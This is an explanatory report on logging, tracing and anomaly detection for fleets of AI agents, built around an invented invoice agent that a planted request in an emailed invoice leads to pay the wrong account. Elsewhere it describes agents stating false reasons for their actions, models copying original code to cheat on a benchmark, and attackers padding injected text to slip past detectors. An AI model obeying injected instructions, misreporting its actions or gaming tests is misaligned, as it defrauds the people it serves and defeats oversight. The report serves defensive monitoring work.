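In this invented example, a supplier phones to say that the company never paid invoice 8052. The bank confirms that it sent 4,100 euros on time, as payment 55310, but to an account the supplier has never used. An investigator searches the log for the payment number and finds this record.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | October 12, 2026, 09:14:07.312 UTC |
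| Agent | invoice-agent-0093 |
| Version | Invoice agent, definition 14, with the model and instructions in use since October 1 |
| User | accountant-112 |
| Delegation path | accountant-112 to invoice-agent-0093 |
| Task and step | Task 8c41, step 7 |
| Tool and arguments | Schedule payment: invoice 8052, 4,100 euros, account ending in 2290 |
| Rule that allowed it | Payment rule, version 6: same region, under 5,000 euros, supplier's bank details unchanged for a month |
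| Result | Accepted as payment 55310 |
| Instruction that led to it | "Pay this week's approved invoices", from accountant-112 at step 1 |

The accountant's instruction doesn't mention an account, so the investigator reads the earlier steps of task 8c41. At step 3 the agent opened the supplier's record, which lists an account ending in 7716. At step 5 it opened the emailed invoice, which contains a request to use the account ending in 2290 from now on.

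The payment rule should have caught this, but it checks only whether the supplier's record has changed recently. The record hadn't changed, because the agent put the new account number straight into the payment. The company can now add a condition that the account in the payment must match the one in the supplier's record. The investigator can also search for other payments to the same account, and for other copies of the agent that opened the same invoice.

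If the record had left out the arguments, she would know that the agent paid an invoice but not where it sent the money. If it had left out the rule's version, she might have tested today's rule instead of the one in force on October 12. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that an agent's identity can refer to: the trained model, the configured agent, the running copy, and the authority somebody delegated to it. The record needs to identify all four because the fault could lie in any of them.

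Most of these fields are familiar from conventional logging. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) set logging rules for US agencies. The rules called for times to the millisecond, a session or transaction number and, where appropriate, the user and the command. They didn't list the instruction that led to the command. For a conventional program, an engineer can usually find the reason for a command in the code.

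### Volume and cost

A million actions a day, logged at 2 kilobytes each, produce 2 gigabytes of records a day, or about 0.7 terabytes a year. If each record also includes the text the agent was working from and takes up 50 kilobytes, the total is about 18 terabytes a year.

The smaller figure is realistic for a conventional log. An official at one US agency told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the agency collects over 13 billion log records a day, totaling almost 15 terabytes. That is about 1.15 kilobytes per record. The agency collects as many records in about seven seconds as the illustrative company does in a day, which is a million.

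The size of the full record depends largely on how the company stores the working text, because a language model generally receives the whole text of its session at every step. Suppose a session has ten steps and each adds 10 kilobytes. Saving the whole text every time takes 550 kilobytes, or 55 per action. Saving only what each step added takes 100 kilobytes, or 10 per action, which reduces the yearly total to 3.7 terabytes. In a session of 100 steps, saving the whole text takes about fifty times as much space. An investigator can rebuild the full text from the additions, but only if no step is missing and the log records whenever the agent's software shortened the earlier text.

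Storing a log is much cheaper than making it searchable. Suppose plain storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month and a search service charges two dollars for each gigabyte it indexes. These prices, like the company's other figures, are assumptions. Storing a full year of 50-kilobyte records would cost about $365 a month, while indexing them would cost about $36,500 a year. Indexing only the short records would cost about $1,460 a year. Even at five times these prices, indexing everything would cost roughly as much as one or two employees.

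CISA recommends a similar division in its August 2026 guidance for federal agencies, the Logging Reference Architecture. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, an organization should decide which records it must be able to search immediately, which can move to cheaper storage, and which must be protected from any change because they may serve as evidence. CISA also warns against keeping complete records only in the search service, since it may remove details when it ingests records.

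### Records that name the wrong party

If the invoice agent had used the accountant's login, the record would show only accountant-112. The investigator might find a matching call in the agent platform's log, if the platform keeps one, but an agent running on a laptop may leave no such record.

A company can comply with a logging rule and still have this problem. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), the memo that replaced Young's rules in May, requires agencies to be able to determine "the identity used for performing operations". If an agent runs under the accountant's login, the log meets that requirement because it correctly names the identity the agent used.

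The delegation path can also be less certain than it looks. The path in the invented record has one link, but an agent may pass part of the job to a sub-agent, which may pass it to another. Otsuka and colleagues note that there is no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. The payment system can check the token it receives, but it may have to rely on the agent platform for information about the earlier links. If the platform is wrong or compromised, the log will show a complete but false delegation path.

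### One number for each task

The investigator's case is task 8c41 in the agent platform and payment 55310 in the payment system. The mail server has a message number for the invoice, and the bank has its own reference. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* explains that even Microsoft's own platforms (Azure AI Services, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio) each have a separate logging mechanism, and recommends sending all the logs to one central workspace.

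Even when all the logs are in one place, an investigator has to match entries by time unless related entries share an ID number. At the company's office-hours rate of 35 actions a second, one payment could match about 140 entries if two systems' clocks might differ by up to two seconds in either direction. The amount and the agent's name would narrow the list, but it would grow again if ten agents shared an account.

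A shared trace identifier solves most of this. When the accountant gives her instruction, the first system creates a random number for the whole task. Every later request carries that number, a number for the current step and the number of the step that caused it. Each system logs all three numbers. An investigator can then collect every entry for the task and arrange them as a tree, with each sub-agent's work under the step that started it.

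The identifier should come from software the model can't influence, since an agent that writes its own identifier could attach its actions to somebody else's task. The company could put the identifier in the session's access token, which the authorization server signs.

The chain still breaks wherever a system discards the number, and a bank or delivery company has no obligation to keep it. It also breaks when agents pass work to each other indirectly. Suppose the complaints agent adds a note to a customer's file on Monday, and the refund agent reads the note on Tuesday and sends money. The two tasks have different numbers, so to connect them, the customer database would have to store the Monday task's number with the note, and the refund agent's log would have to record that it read the note.

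### An agent's explanation of its actions

Suppose that just before the payment, the invoice agent writes in its working text that it confirmed the new account with the supplier. The log contains no message to the supplier, so the investigator knows this is false. She can rely on the log here because the mail system writes its entries independently of the agent.

Other explanations are harder to check. The agent might write that it chose the account on the invoice because that account was more recent. A model generates this explanation the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what caused the payment. The agent may have obeyed the request in the invoice, or it may have used whichever account number it read last.

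The investigator can test the cause by rerunning the session in a sandbox, with and without the sentence that asks for the new account. One run of each proves little, because a model's responses vary. If the agent pays the wrong account in 45 of 50 runs with the sentence and in none of 50 without it, the sentence is almost certainly the cause. The test requires the session's complete text, the same model version and realistic copies of the tools. If the supplier has since withdrawn the model, she can't repeat the session exactly.

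Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Actions can be logged this way because other systems can confirm them. When an agent logs its intent, tamper-proof storage shows only that nobody has changed the agent's explanation since it was written. CISA advises agencies that use AI to analyze logs to treat the AI's output as derived data, not as an authoritative record. A company could reasonably treat an agent's stated reasons the same way, as leads for investigators to check.

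### Making changes to the log detectable

An intruder who controls an agent has a reason to delete the records of what it did, and so does an employee who misused one. A common protection uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if the data changes at all. The logging system calculates each record's hash from that record and the previous hash:

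h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1))

where r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. If somebody changes the account number in record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

An intruder who controls the logging server could alter a record and recalculate all the later hashes. The company therefore has to regularly copy the latest hash somewhere the server can't alter it, such as write-once storage or an outside auditor. With hourly copies, an intruder could rewrite at most an hour of records, about 42,000 on average, without detection. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, says a record is evidence if a stranger can recompute it. A laptop can recalculate a day's chain of short records in seconds, so an auditor doesn't have to take the company's word for the result.

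Hashes don't detect actions that were never logged. Young's rules partly addressed this by requiring an alert whenever logging stopped unexpectedly, but logging doesn't stop when an agent bypasses the logged route. Comparing two independent logs is a better check. If the payment system lists 212 payments by invoice agents and the agent platform lists 211, somebody should look for the missing one.

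### What happened when US agencies had to log more

The US government has already tried to require detailed logging on many conventional systems. Young issued the rules in August 2021, after attackers broke into federal agencies through tampered updates to SolarWinds software. Agencies had two years to reach tier 3, the highest of four tiers numbered from 0. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that only 3 of 23 civilian agencies had done so by the deadline. Another three were at tier 1, and the other 17 were at tier 0.

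The tiers made the failure look worse than it was. An agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the requirements for tier 1, and one agency that had completed 98% of the requirements still counted as tier 0. But the agencies also described serious obstacles. Officials at 17 agencies cited funding or other resources, 17 needed more storage, and 12 had gaps in their technology or complications with existing systems, such as older ones. One agency estimated that compliance would take more than nine years without enough extra money for contractors. Another expected to need a team three times as large to handle the data.

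One agency that collected 7 terabytes of logs a day would have had to collect 70. At the prices assumed above, indexing them would raise its yearly bill from about $5 million to $51 million. The illustrative company's full records come to 50 gigabytes a day, less than 1% of what this agency already collected, so the company should be able to handle the volume. It is more likely to struggle with older systems. If its agents use a twenty-year-old ledger with no field for a task number, the company can't trace a task past that point. Two of the three agencies that succeeded, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work they had begun before the rules appeared.

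In May 2026 Vought withdrew the rules, writing that some requirements had "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies had also needed new analytical tools to understand and act on the data. Vought's memo requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Agencies' progress now depends on the percentage of their systems at each level, so it is no longer all or nothing.

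Under the new scheme, the highest level with a deadline requires logs to be searchable for only three months, so an agency could meet every deadline and still fall short of the six-month minimum. CyberScoop reported that an analyst was concerned about withdrawing the old rules before all the new ones were in place.

It is too early to tell whether the lighter rules work better. In May, all 19 of GAO's recommendations that agencies fully implement the logging requirements were still open, and GAO will now judge progress against the new memo. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that CISA published its architecture on August 20, which started the deadlines. Agencies' plans were therefore due on November 18. Agencies have until December 18 to reach the first level and July 6, 2027 to reach the third.

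### Ways to keep less

A company can shrink its log by keeping a sample, storing summaries, or saving full records only for risky actions. The table applies several methods to the wrong payment. It assumes that 5% of actions are risky and that full records contain the whole working text unless stated otherwise.

| What the company keeps | Terabytes a year | What the investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
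| A full record of every action | 18 | The payment and everything the agent had read |
| Only the text each step added | 3.7 | The same, after rebuilding the text |
| One in ten sessions, in full | 1.8 | Nothing, nine times out of ten |
| Full records of risky actions and short records of the rest | 1.6 | The payment and everything the agent had read before it |
| A short record of every action | 0.7 | The payment and the name of the invoice file, but not its text |

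Sampling works well for measuring how often agents fail or how long they take, but badly for investigating one event. A company that samples should keep whole sessions. If it kept each action independently with a probability of one in ten, the chance of keeping a complete ten-action session would be one in ten billion. It could also wait until each session ends and keep those that produced an error. This would not have kept the record of the wrong payment, because every step succeeded and the rule allowed the payment.

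Summaries take up the least space. A summary such as "Invoice agents made 212 payments today, totaling 388,000 euros" is useful to a manager but contains no account numbers. CISA warns that summarized records may be inadequate as soon as an analyst begins to investigate. A language model could write a more detailed summary of each session, but it would have to predict which details might matter later, and an attacker's text in the session could influence what it leaves out.

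Keeping detailed logs only for risky actions works well for payments, where the risky step is easy to recognize in advance, but poorly for data theft, which can consist entirely of reading. Each time a hijacked agent opened a customer's record, the action would look harmless and get only a short log entry. The company would know which records the agent had opened, but might not have the text that hijacked it.

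At the assumed prices, the company has little financial reason to delete records quickly, and it can't know when it will need them. The intruders who read Microsoft executives' email had access for about seven weeks before Microsoft noticed, so a company that deleted full records after 30 days would have lost those from the start of a similar attack. Keeping full records for 90 days would take 4.5 terabytes, but their contents are a better reason to delete them than the cost of storage.

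### Personal data and secrets in the log

The refund agent's full records include customers' complaints, addresses and perhaps details of an illness that explains a late return. The invoice agent's records include bank account details. Kim and colleagues list logging among the ways agents can leak personal data. A record may also contain a working access token.

People can also use the combined log to get around the company's permissions. The customer database may limit each agent to one region, but anyone who can search the log can read what all 5,000 agents have read. Young's rules limited log access to people with a job-related need and required agencies to record who looked at the logs. The company can also remove tokens and passwords before it stores a record, and keep the working text under stricter permissions than the short records.

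Deleting one customer's data from a hash chain would normally break the chain. To avoid this, the company can store the personal text separately and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text without affecting the other records. It should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise somebody could recover a short item, such as an account number, by trying every possibility.

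### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the retention rule for suppliers, who must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a set of compliance notes from the industrial company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for organizations that use such systems.

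artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows that the postponement of the human oversight rules, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, also covers these duties. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the original date for the first group. Detailed technical standards are late as well. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, counts one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

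Storage would not be an obstacle. If the company ran 25 copies of an agent that ranks job applicants, their full records for six months would take up about 46 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough to satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a log entry stating that a recruiter approved a ranking doesn't show whether she reviewed it carefully. To show that, the company would also have to record what she saw, how long she looked at it and how often she disagreed, so it would be keeping a detailed log of its employee as well as its agent.

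## Can anomaly detection across all agents replace individual review?

The illustrative company's log grows by a million entries a day, far more than its staff could read. Anomaly detection software flags behavior that departs from a learned or stated norm, so people have to read only what it flags. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* contrasts it with signature detection, which looks for patterns already identified as attacks. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks that signatures can't match, but it also flags harmless behavior that happens to be unusual.

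### Four kinds of comparison

A detector can compare invoice-agent-0093, the agent that sent 4,100 euros to the wrong account, with its own past behavior. For 30 days, the detector records which systems the agent opens and how often it signs in. If the agent usually signs in about 20 times a day, 60 sign-ins in one day raise an alarm. A more detailed version, *TraceAegis* (2025), learns which groups of steps recur in an agent's normal runs and what conditions they satisfy, then checks each new run against them. Both methods need past behavior to learn from. The company's agents are useful for six months on average, so 30 days of learning takes up about a sixth of that time.

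The detector can also compare the agent with the other 24 copies of the invoice agent. Together the 25 copies run 500 sessions a day, so the detector has a baseline for a new copy from its first hour. If 24 copies email only suppliers and one emails a private address, that copy stands out. A copy that handles a different region may also stand out, even if nothing is wrong.

Comparing an agent's actions with its stated purpose requires no history. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the newest step serves some other goal. Coding agents already use a similar automated review of single actions, but a company can also run AlignmentCheck on finished sessions.

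Some patterns appear only across several agents. Suppose 14 copies of the invoice agent each pay one invoice, and the invoices come from nine suppliers but all the payments go to the account ending in 2290. Each payment looks ordinary on its own. The detector can find the pattern only if it groups payments by bank account instead of by agent, which requires all the records to be in one place. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of 45 customer service agents divided among three teams, each with its own monitoring system. Each system learns its own baseline, so none can find a pattern that crosses teams.

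### The signals Microsoft uses

Microsoft builds a baseline for each agent that has an Entra identity and looks for four kinds of suspicious activity:

- The agent tries to reach a resource it doesn't usually use.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach a resource it isn't authorized to use.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whose own account is at risk.

Microsoft also flags agents whose activity matches known attack patterns, and administrators can manually mark an agent as compromised. None of these signals compares an agent with others of the same kind, or its actions with the user's request.

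An administrator can set a policy that blocks any agent rated high-risk. Microsoft calls detection and blocking "operationally inseparable" because the policy needs detections to identify risky agents, and detections don't block anything by themselves. But all the detections are currently "offline", meaning Microsoft calculates them after the sign-in. The policy can therefore block an agent's later requests but not the one that triggered the detection.

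None of the four signals would have caught the wrong payment. Invoice-agent-0093 opened its usual inbox, signed in as often as usual, had no requests refused, and worked for an accountant whose user account had not been compromised. The only error was the bank account number, which is sent to the payment system but not to Entra.

An administrator's response to an alarm also affects later alarms. Microsoft's system will avoid flagging similar activity if she chooses "confirm safe", but will continue to check for it if she chooses "dismiss". If she marks a real attack as safe just to clear her queue, she makes similar attacks harder to find.

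### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that ten of the company's million daily actions are harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Both rates sound good. The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(harmful | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags. The detector catches 9.9 of the ten harmful actions on average. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms are real.

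| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000. Raising the detection rate hardly matters, since even a 100% rate would add only 0.1 real alarms a day.

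Axelsson reached a similar figure in 2000 for a site with a couple of dozen users. He assumed a million audit records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught everything, and 58% if it caught 70%. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills led him to doubt that people would take alarms seriously if half were false.

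Despite his argument, a detector with 1% real alarms can still be useful, because an action it flags is about 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. Investigating 1,010 alarms at ten minutes each would take 168 hours, or a full shift for 21 people, while approving every action would take more than 1,000 people. A bank might consider the 21 investigators worth the cost. But each would handle 48 alarms a day and find a real one only about every second day. They might become less careful, since Anthropic's testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after only 50 prompts.

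### Counting alarms by agent

The company can improve these odds without a better detector by investigating agents with several alarms instead of each alarm separately. If the 1,000 daily false alarms fall at random on 5,000 agents, about 900 agents will have at least one on a given day. Four or more will fall on the same innocent agent in a day only once every three or four days.

If one hijacked agent commits all ten harmful actions, it sets off nine or ten alarms, so a rule that reports only agents with at least four alarms in a day would almost certainly catch it. If this happened every day, nearly 80% of the reports would be correct, even though the false-positive rate for each action is still 0.1%.

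The same rule would miss ten agents that commit one harmful action each, because each would have a single alarm, like 900 others. If the ten actions all involve one supplier or one bank account, counting alarms by supplier or account could group them. The company can keep several such counts, but each adds some false reports.

In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster. At the end of a quarter, a few invoice agents might handle unfamiliar tasks and set off dozens of false alarms each. If 20 agents produced 50 apiece, the rule would report all 20 alongside the hijacked one. An investigator would still have only 21 cases to review instead of 1,010 alarms.

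Microsoft's "unified risk signals" combine warnings from several products about one user within the same period, so several moderate warnings can add up to a high-risk rating (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's description doesn't extend this to agents.

Grouping takes time, however. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector pointless. If a company waits for the fourth alarm before acting, the agent will already have completed four suspicious actions.

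### Tests of detectors on AI agents

Recent experiments mostly score whole sessions after they end. The table includes results from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) and *StepShield* (2026). The last column applies each false-positive rate to the illustrative company's 100,000 sessions a day.

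| Test data | Detector | Bad sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms a day at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | Statistical model of tools and behavior | 77% | 19% | 19,000 |
| AgentDrift | Neural network that reads the order of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 4,500 |
| AgentDrift | AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31% | 31,000 |
| AgentDojo | AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 3,800 |
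| AgentDojo | AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90% | 17% | 17,000 |
| RAS-Eval | Best classifier of tool-call text | 93% | 7.1% | 7,100 |
| StepShield | Language model as judge | 95% | 5.6% | 5,600 |

Abbasi and colleagues used artificial attacks, as did Zavrak. A language model wrote all 12,536 sessions in AgentDrift. AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues used to test Progent, provides recorded runs of real models, but the tasks are simulated. In RAS-Eval, the attacks alter what an agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, or both.

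Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of the statistical model's alarms would be real. At the illustrative company, 2% would be 2,000 hijacked sessions a day, which would be a disaster even with a detector. If ten sessions a day were hijacked, about one alarm in 2,500 would be real. *StepShield* reports a much better figure, 60%, but it assumes that the 8.1% share of rogue runs in its test set is realistic. If ten sessions in 100,000 were rogue, about one in 590 of its judge's alarms would be real.

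The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless session. The statistical model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the difficult ones, so a company whose normal work looks odd would have many more false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors concerned safe runs. It proposes using runs already known to be safe to pick out the false alarms.

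Detectors can also learn quirks of their training data instead of signs of an attack. One of Abbasi and colleagues' models, which only counted words, caught 76% of AgentDrift's attacks with no false alarms. It had learned quirks such as the presence of "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. On another dataset, AgentDojo, neither this model nor any other detector trained on AgentDrift ranked sessions better than chance. AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either dataset, did much better at ranking AgentDojo's sessions. Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo before, so that result may somewhat overstate how well it works.

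Detectors can also raise more false alarms when a company keeps connecting its agents to new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all known tools, the statistical model's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the neural network's from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names at random during training was a simple remedy that kept the network's rate between 5% and 7%. An attacker could also exploit the patterns a detector relies on. Adding 1,200 characters to the malicious text reduced the share of attacks the statistical model caught from 77% to 3%, because it had learned to associate short tool responses with attacks. The researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still fool an agent.

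Zavrak shows that a detector needs the text of tool calls. He measured how often a detector would rank a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50% is chance. A neural network reached 64% with only tool names, response lengths and a code standing for the inputs, and 92% with the text of inputs and responses. The company could save storage by keeping only short log records, but they would be a poor basis for this kind of detection.

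Even with the text, the network caught only 37% of attacks that changed just a tool's input, compared with 87% of those that changed both the input and the response. The 37% figure comes from just 57 attacks. Zavrak suggests that replacing one value, such as a file path, may be too small a change to stand out from normal variation. The wrong payment also differed from a correct one by a single value, the account number.

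### When many agents fail together

Comparing agents with each other works only if they don't all make the same mistake. The company's 25 invoice agents share a model and instructions, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose they all begin to treat payment reminders as new invoices and pay some bills twice. The detector would flag none of them, because they all behave the same way. If one copy still ran an older model that handled reminders correctly, the detector would flag that copy.

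Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe the problem mathematically. They consider the part of each agent's behavior that isn't a correct response to the facts. If N agents each have a variance of σ² in this part, and the average correlation between any two agents is ρ, then the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, because independent errors cancel out, while the second stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of 25 agents has 52% of a single agent's variance, and a group of 5,000 has 50%.

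Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and found that adding agents could not reduce variance below about half that of a single model. More capable models behaved more alike. In a simulated market, agents with sound information brought prices closer to true value. When every agent received the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The researchers leave open whether this happens outside financial markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that adding agents doesn't reduce the risk from a model they all share.

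Models from different suppliers tend to make the same mistakes, so buying from several helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These studies cover trading, exam questions and forecasts, so they don't measure how often invoice agents would fail together, but they do make it unsafe to treat 25 agreeing copies as 25 independent opinions.

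To find a shared fault, the company needs a comparison that doesn't depend on the agents. For instance, the accounting system could compare total payments to each supplier with total purchase orders. This would reveal the double payments even if every copy made them.

### A new model changes every baseline

A model update can also make an agent's past behavior a misleading baseline. The updated agent might open records in a different order or check each invoice twice. If all 5,000 agents use the same model, their baselines all become outdated on the same day, and the detector may raise thousands of false alarms. If an administrator then raises the alarm threshold, the detector may miss real attacks.

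*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending each affected agent, deleting its old baseline and building a new one through tests before the agent returns to work. It allows no exceptions for agents in its first two risk tiers. The rule is sound for agents that handle large payments, but a company that runs all its agents on one model would have to suspend them all.

The company may not even know that a model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in ChatGPT-5's long conversations reversed between two tests, run two months apart under the same model name. Answers also vary when the model hasn't changed, which complicates such tests. When researchers repeated a question to the same version in an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of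 the time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect a silent change by the supplier, but a single failure could also be chance.

If a supplier offers fixed model versions, the company can update in stages and compare updated copies with the rest. The more copies it updates first, the sooner it is likely to notice a fault. If the new model mishandles 1% of sessions, the company needs about 300 sessions for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once. One updated copy would take 15 days to run that many, and five copies would take three. All 25 copies would take less than a day, but updating them all would leave none on the old version for comparison.

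### Harm that looks normal

Some harm involves no unusual behavior. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the structure of an agent's run. If an invoice agent notices a duplicate bill and fails to mention it, the log shows ordinary steps and text.

A patient attacker can also stay within normal limits. Suppose a hijacked refund agent reads one extra customer record in each of its 20 daily sessions. Its actions rise from 200 to 220 a day, which is probably within normal variation, yet it copies 600 records a month. If the attacker controls all 25 copies of the agent, the total is 15,000. Axelsson mentions that an attacker can also teach the detector to treat malicious activity as normal. If the company recalculates its baseline every month, the extra reads would gradually become part of it.

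In other cases, harmful and harmless software behave identically. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways of finding unapproved agents on work computers, using 12 agents and nine harmless workloads. Some of the harmless programs were "twins" that differed from an agent only in which remote service they contacted. Rules based on behavior couldn't tell the twins from the agents, but a detector that checked the service's identity could. The test was small, and its designers had corrected their detector using some of the same cases. Still, it illustrates why anomaly detection can't replace identity records, since whether an action is authorized may depend on who is acting and for whom, even when the behavior is the same.

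Recent models are also becoming harder to monitor.

### What a view of the whole fleet can find

Looking at all agents together can reveal problems that individual reviewers would miss however careful they were. For example, a reviewer who examined any one of the 14 payments to the same account would see a normal amount, an approved invoice and a regular supplier.

Gradual growth of access is similar. Suppose every agent gains one permission a month, and its sponsor approves each one for a good reason. After six months, an agent that started with six permissions has twelve. No single decision was clearly wrong, but a monthly count would show the company's total permissions climbing from 30,000 toward 45,000.

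A manager who reviews 50 agents may also keep an idle one because it has never caused trouble. A search of the sign-in records finds every agent that has been idle for 60 days. Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* describes how the registry identifies agents whose creators have left and gathers each agent's high-severity alerts in one column. Such searches have few false positives because they check recorded facts instead of estimating what is unusual.

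The best evidence that comparing groups can uncover unknown problems comes from Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*. Their tool works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each action and its likely purpose, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. The tool places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together.
3. It highlights areas where one group of agents is much more active than the others.
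4. A person reads a few actions from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used it to find a flaw that nobody had planted in Commit0, a test in which AI models have to rewrite deleted code. Several models were copying the original code from the project's history. After the test's maintainers closed this loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 19%.

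Across three datasets, a reviewer using Hodoscope would find the first confirmed case of cheating within about four actions, compared with 6 to 91 when picking at random, a 6- to 23-fold reduction. A language model that judged actions one at a time could miss the cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 described one search of a project's history that was part of the cheating as "a routine investigation step" until the researchers told it about the loophole.

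In these tests, though, the cheating was common enough to form a visible cluster, at 1 to 2% of actions in two of the three sets. Hodoscope is less useful for misbehavior that happens only once. It also loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally, which might happen if the whole fleet shared a faulty model.

### Combining detection, limits and review

An alarm helps less when harm occurs quickly, because a hijacked agent keeps acting while the company detects the problem, decides what to do and cuts off access. At Cloudflare, an automated alert came within two minutes and staff disabled the account 35 minutes later. An agent that sent one request a second could make up to 2,220 requests in those 37 minutes. If the alert disabled the agent automatically and its tokens stopped working five minutes later, the agent could still make up to 420. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem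 partner for agent security and governance* warns that agents can misuse tools or overshare data "in seconds", and announces a preview of software that can block coding agents while they run.

A single action is enough to cause some harms. By the time an alarm goes off, it is too late to recall an email, and the bank may not recover a payment. The Replit agent erased 1,206 records in seconds, and the thieves at Binance moved the money within four minutes. A control has to stop such actions before they take effect.

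| Harm | Time it takes | What should prevent or limit it | What detection can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a criminal | One action | A check that the account matches the supplier's record, and approval for large sums | Other payments to the same account |
| Deletion of records | Seconds | No permission to delete, or a way to restore the records | The extent of the damage |
| Bulk copying of customer data | Minutes | Access to one customer per session, and an hourly cap | A copy that reads more than the others |
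| Slow copying of customer data | Weeks | Access to one customer per session | Unusual totals over a month |
| Surplus access and abandoned agents | Months | Expiry dates | Agents with growing access, no owner or no activity |
| A fault in a shared model | Varies | Updates in stages | Differences between old and new copies |

Limits also reduce the damage an attacker can do before an alarm stops the attack. Each refund agent normally takes about 25 actions an hour during the working day. If the company capped it at 60, an attacker who had control for Cloudflare's 37 minutes could take about 37 actions instead of 2,220. The cap works even if the attack goes undetected, and it rarely interferes with normal work. Rules about sequences of permitted actions can reduce the damage further, for example by allowing an agent that has just read a supplier's bank details to email only that supplier.

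The company could then automatically pause any agent with four or more alarms in a day. If false alarms occurred at random, it would wrongly pause an agent only once or twice a week, and the other 24 copies could take over its work. Automatic pausing would be dangerous after a model update, when thousands of agents might look abnormal at once. The company should therefore require a person's approval to pause more than a set number of agents, perhaps 50.

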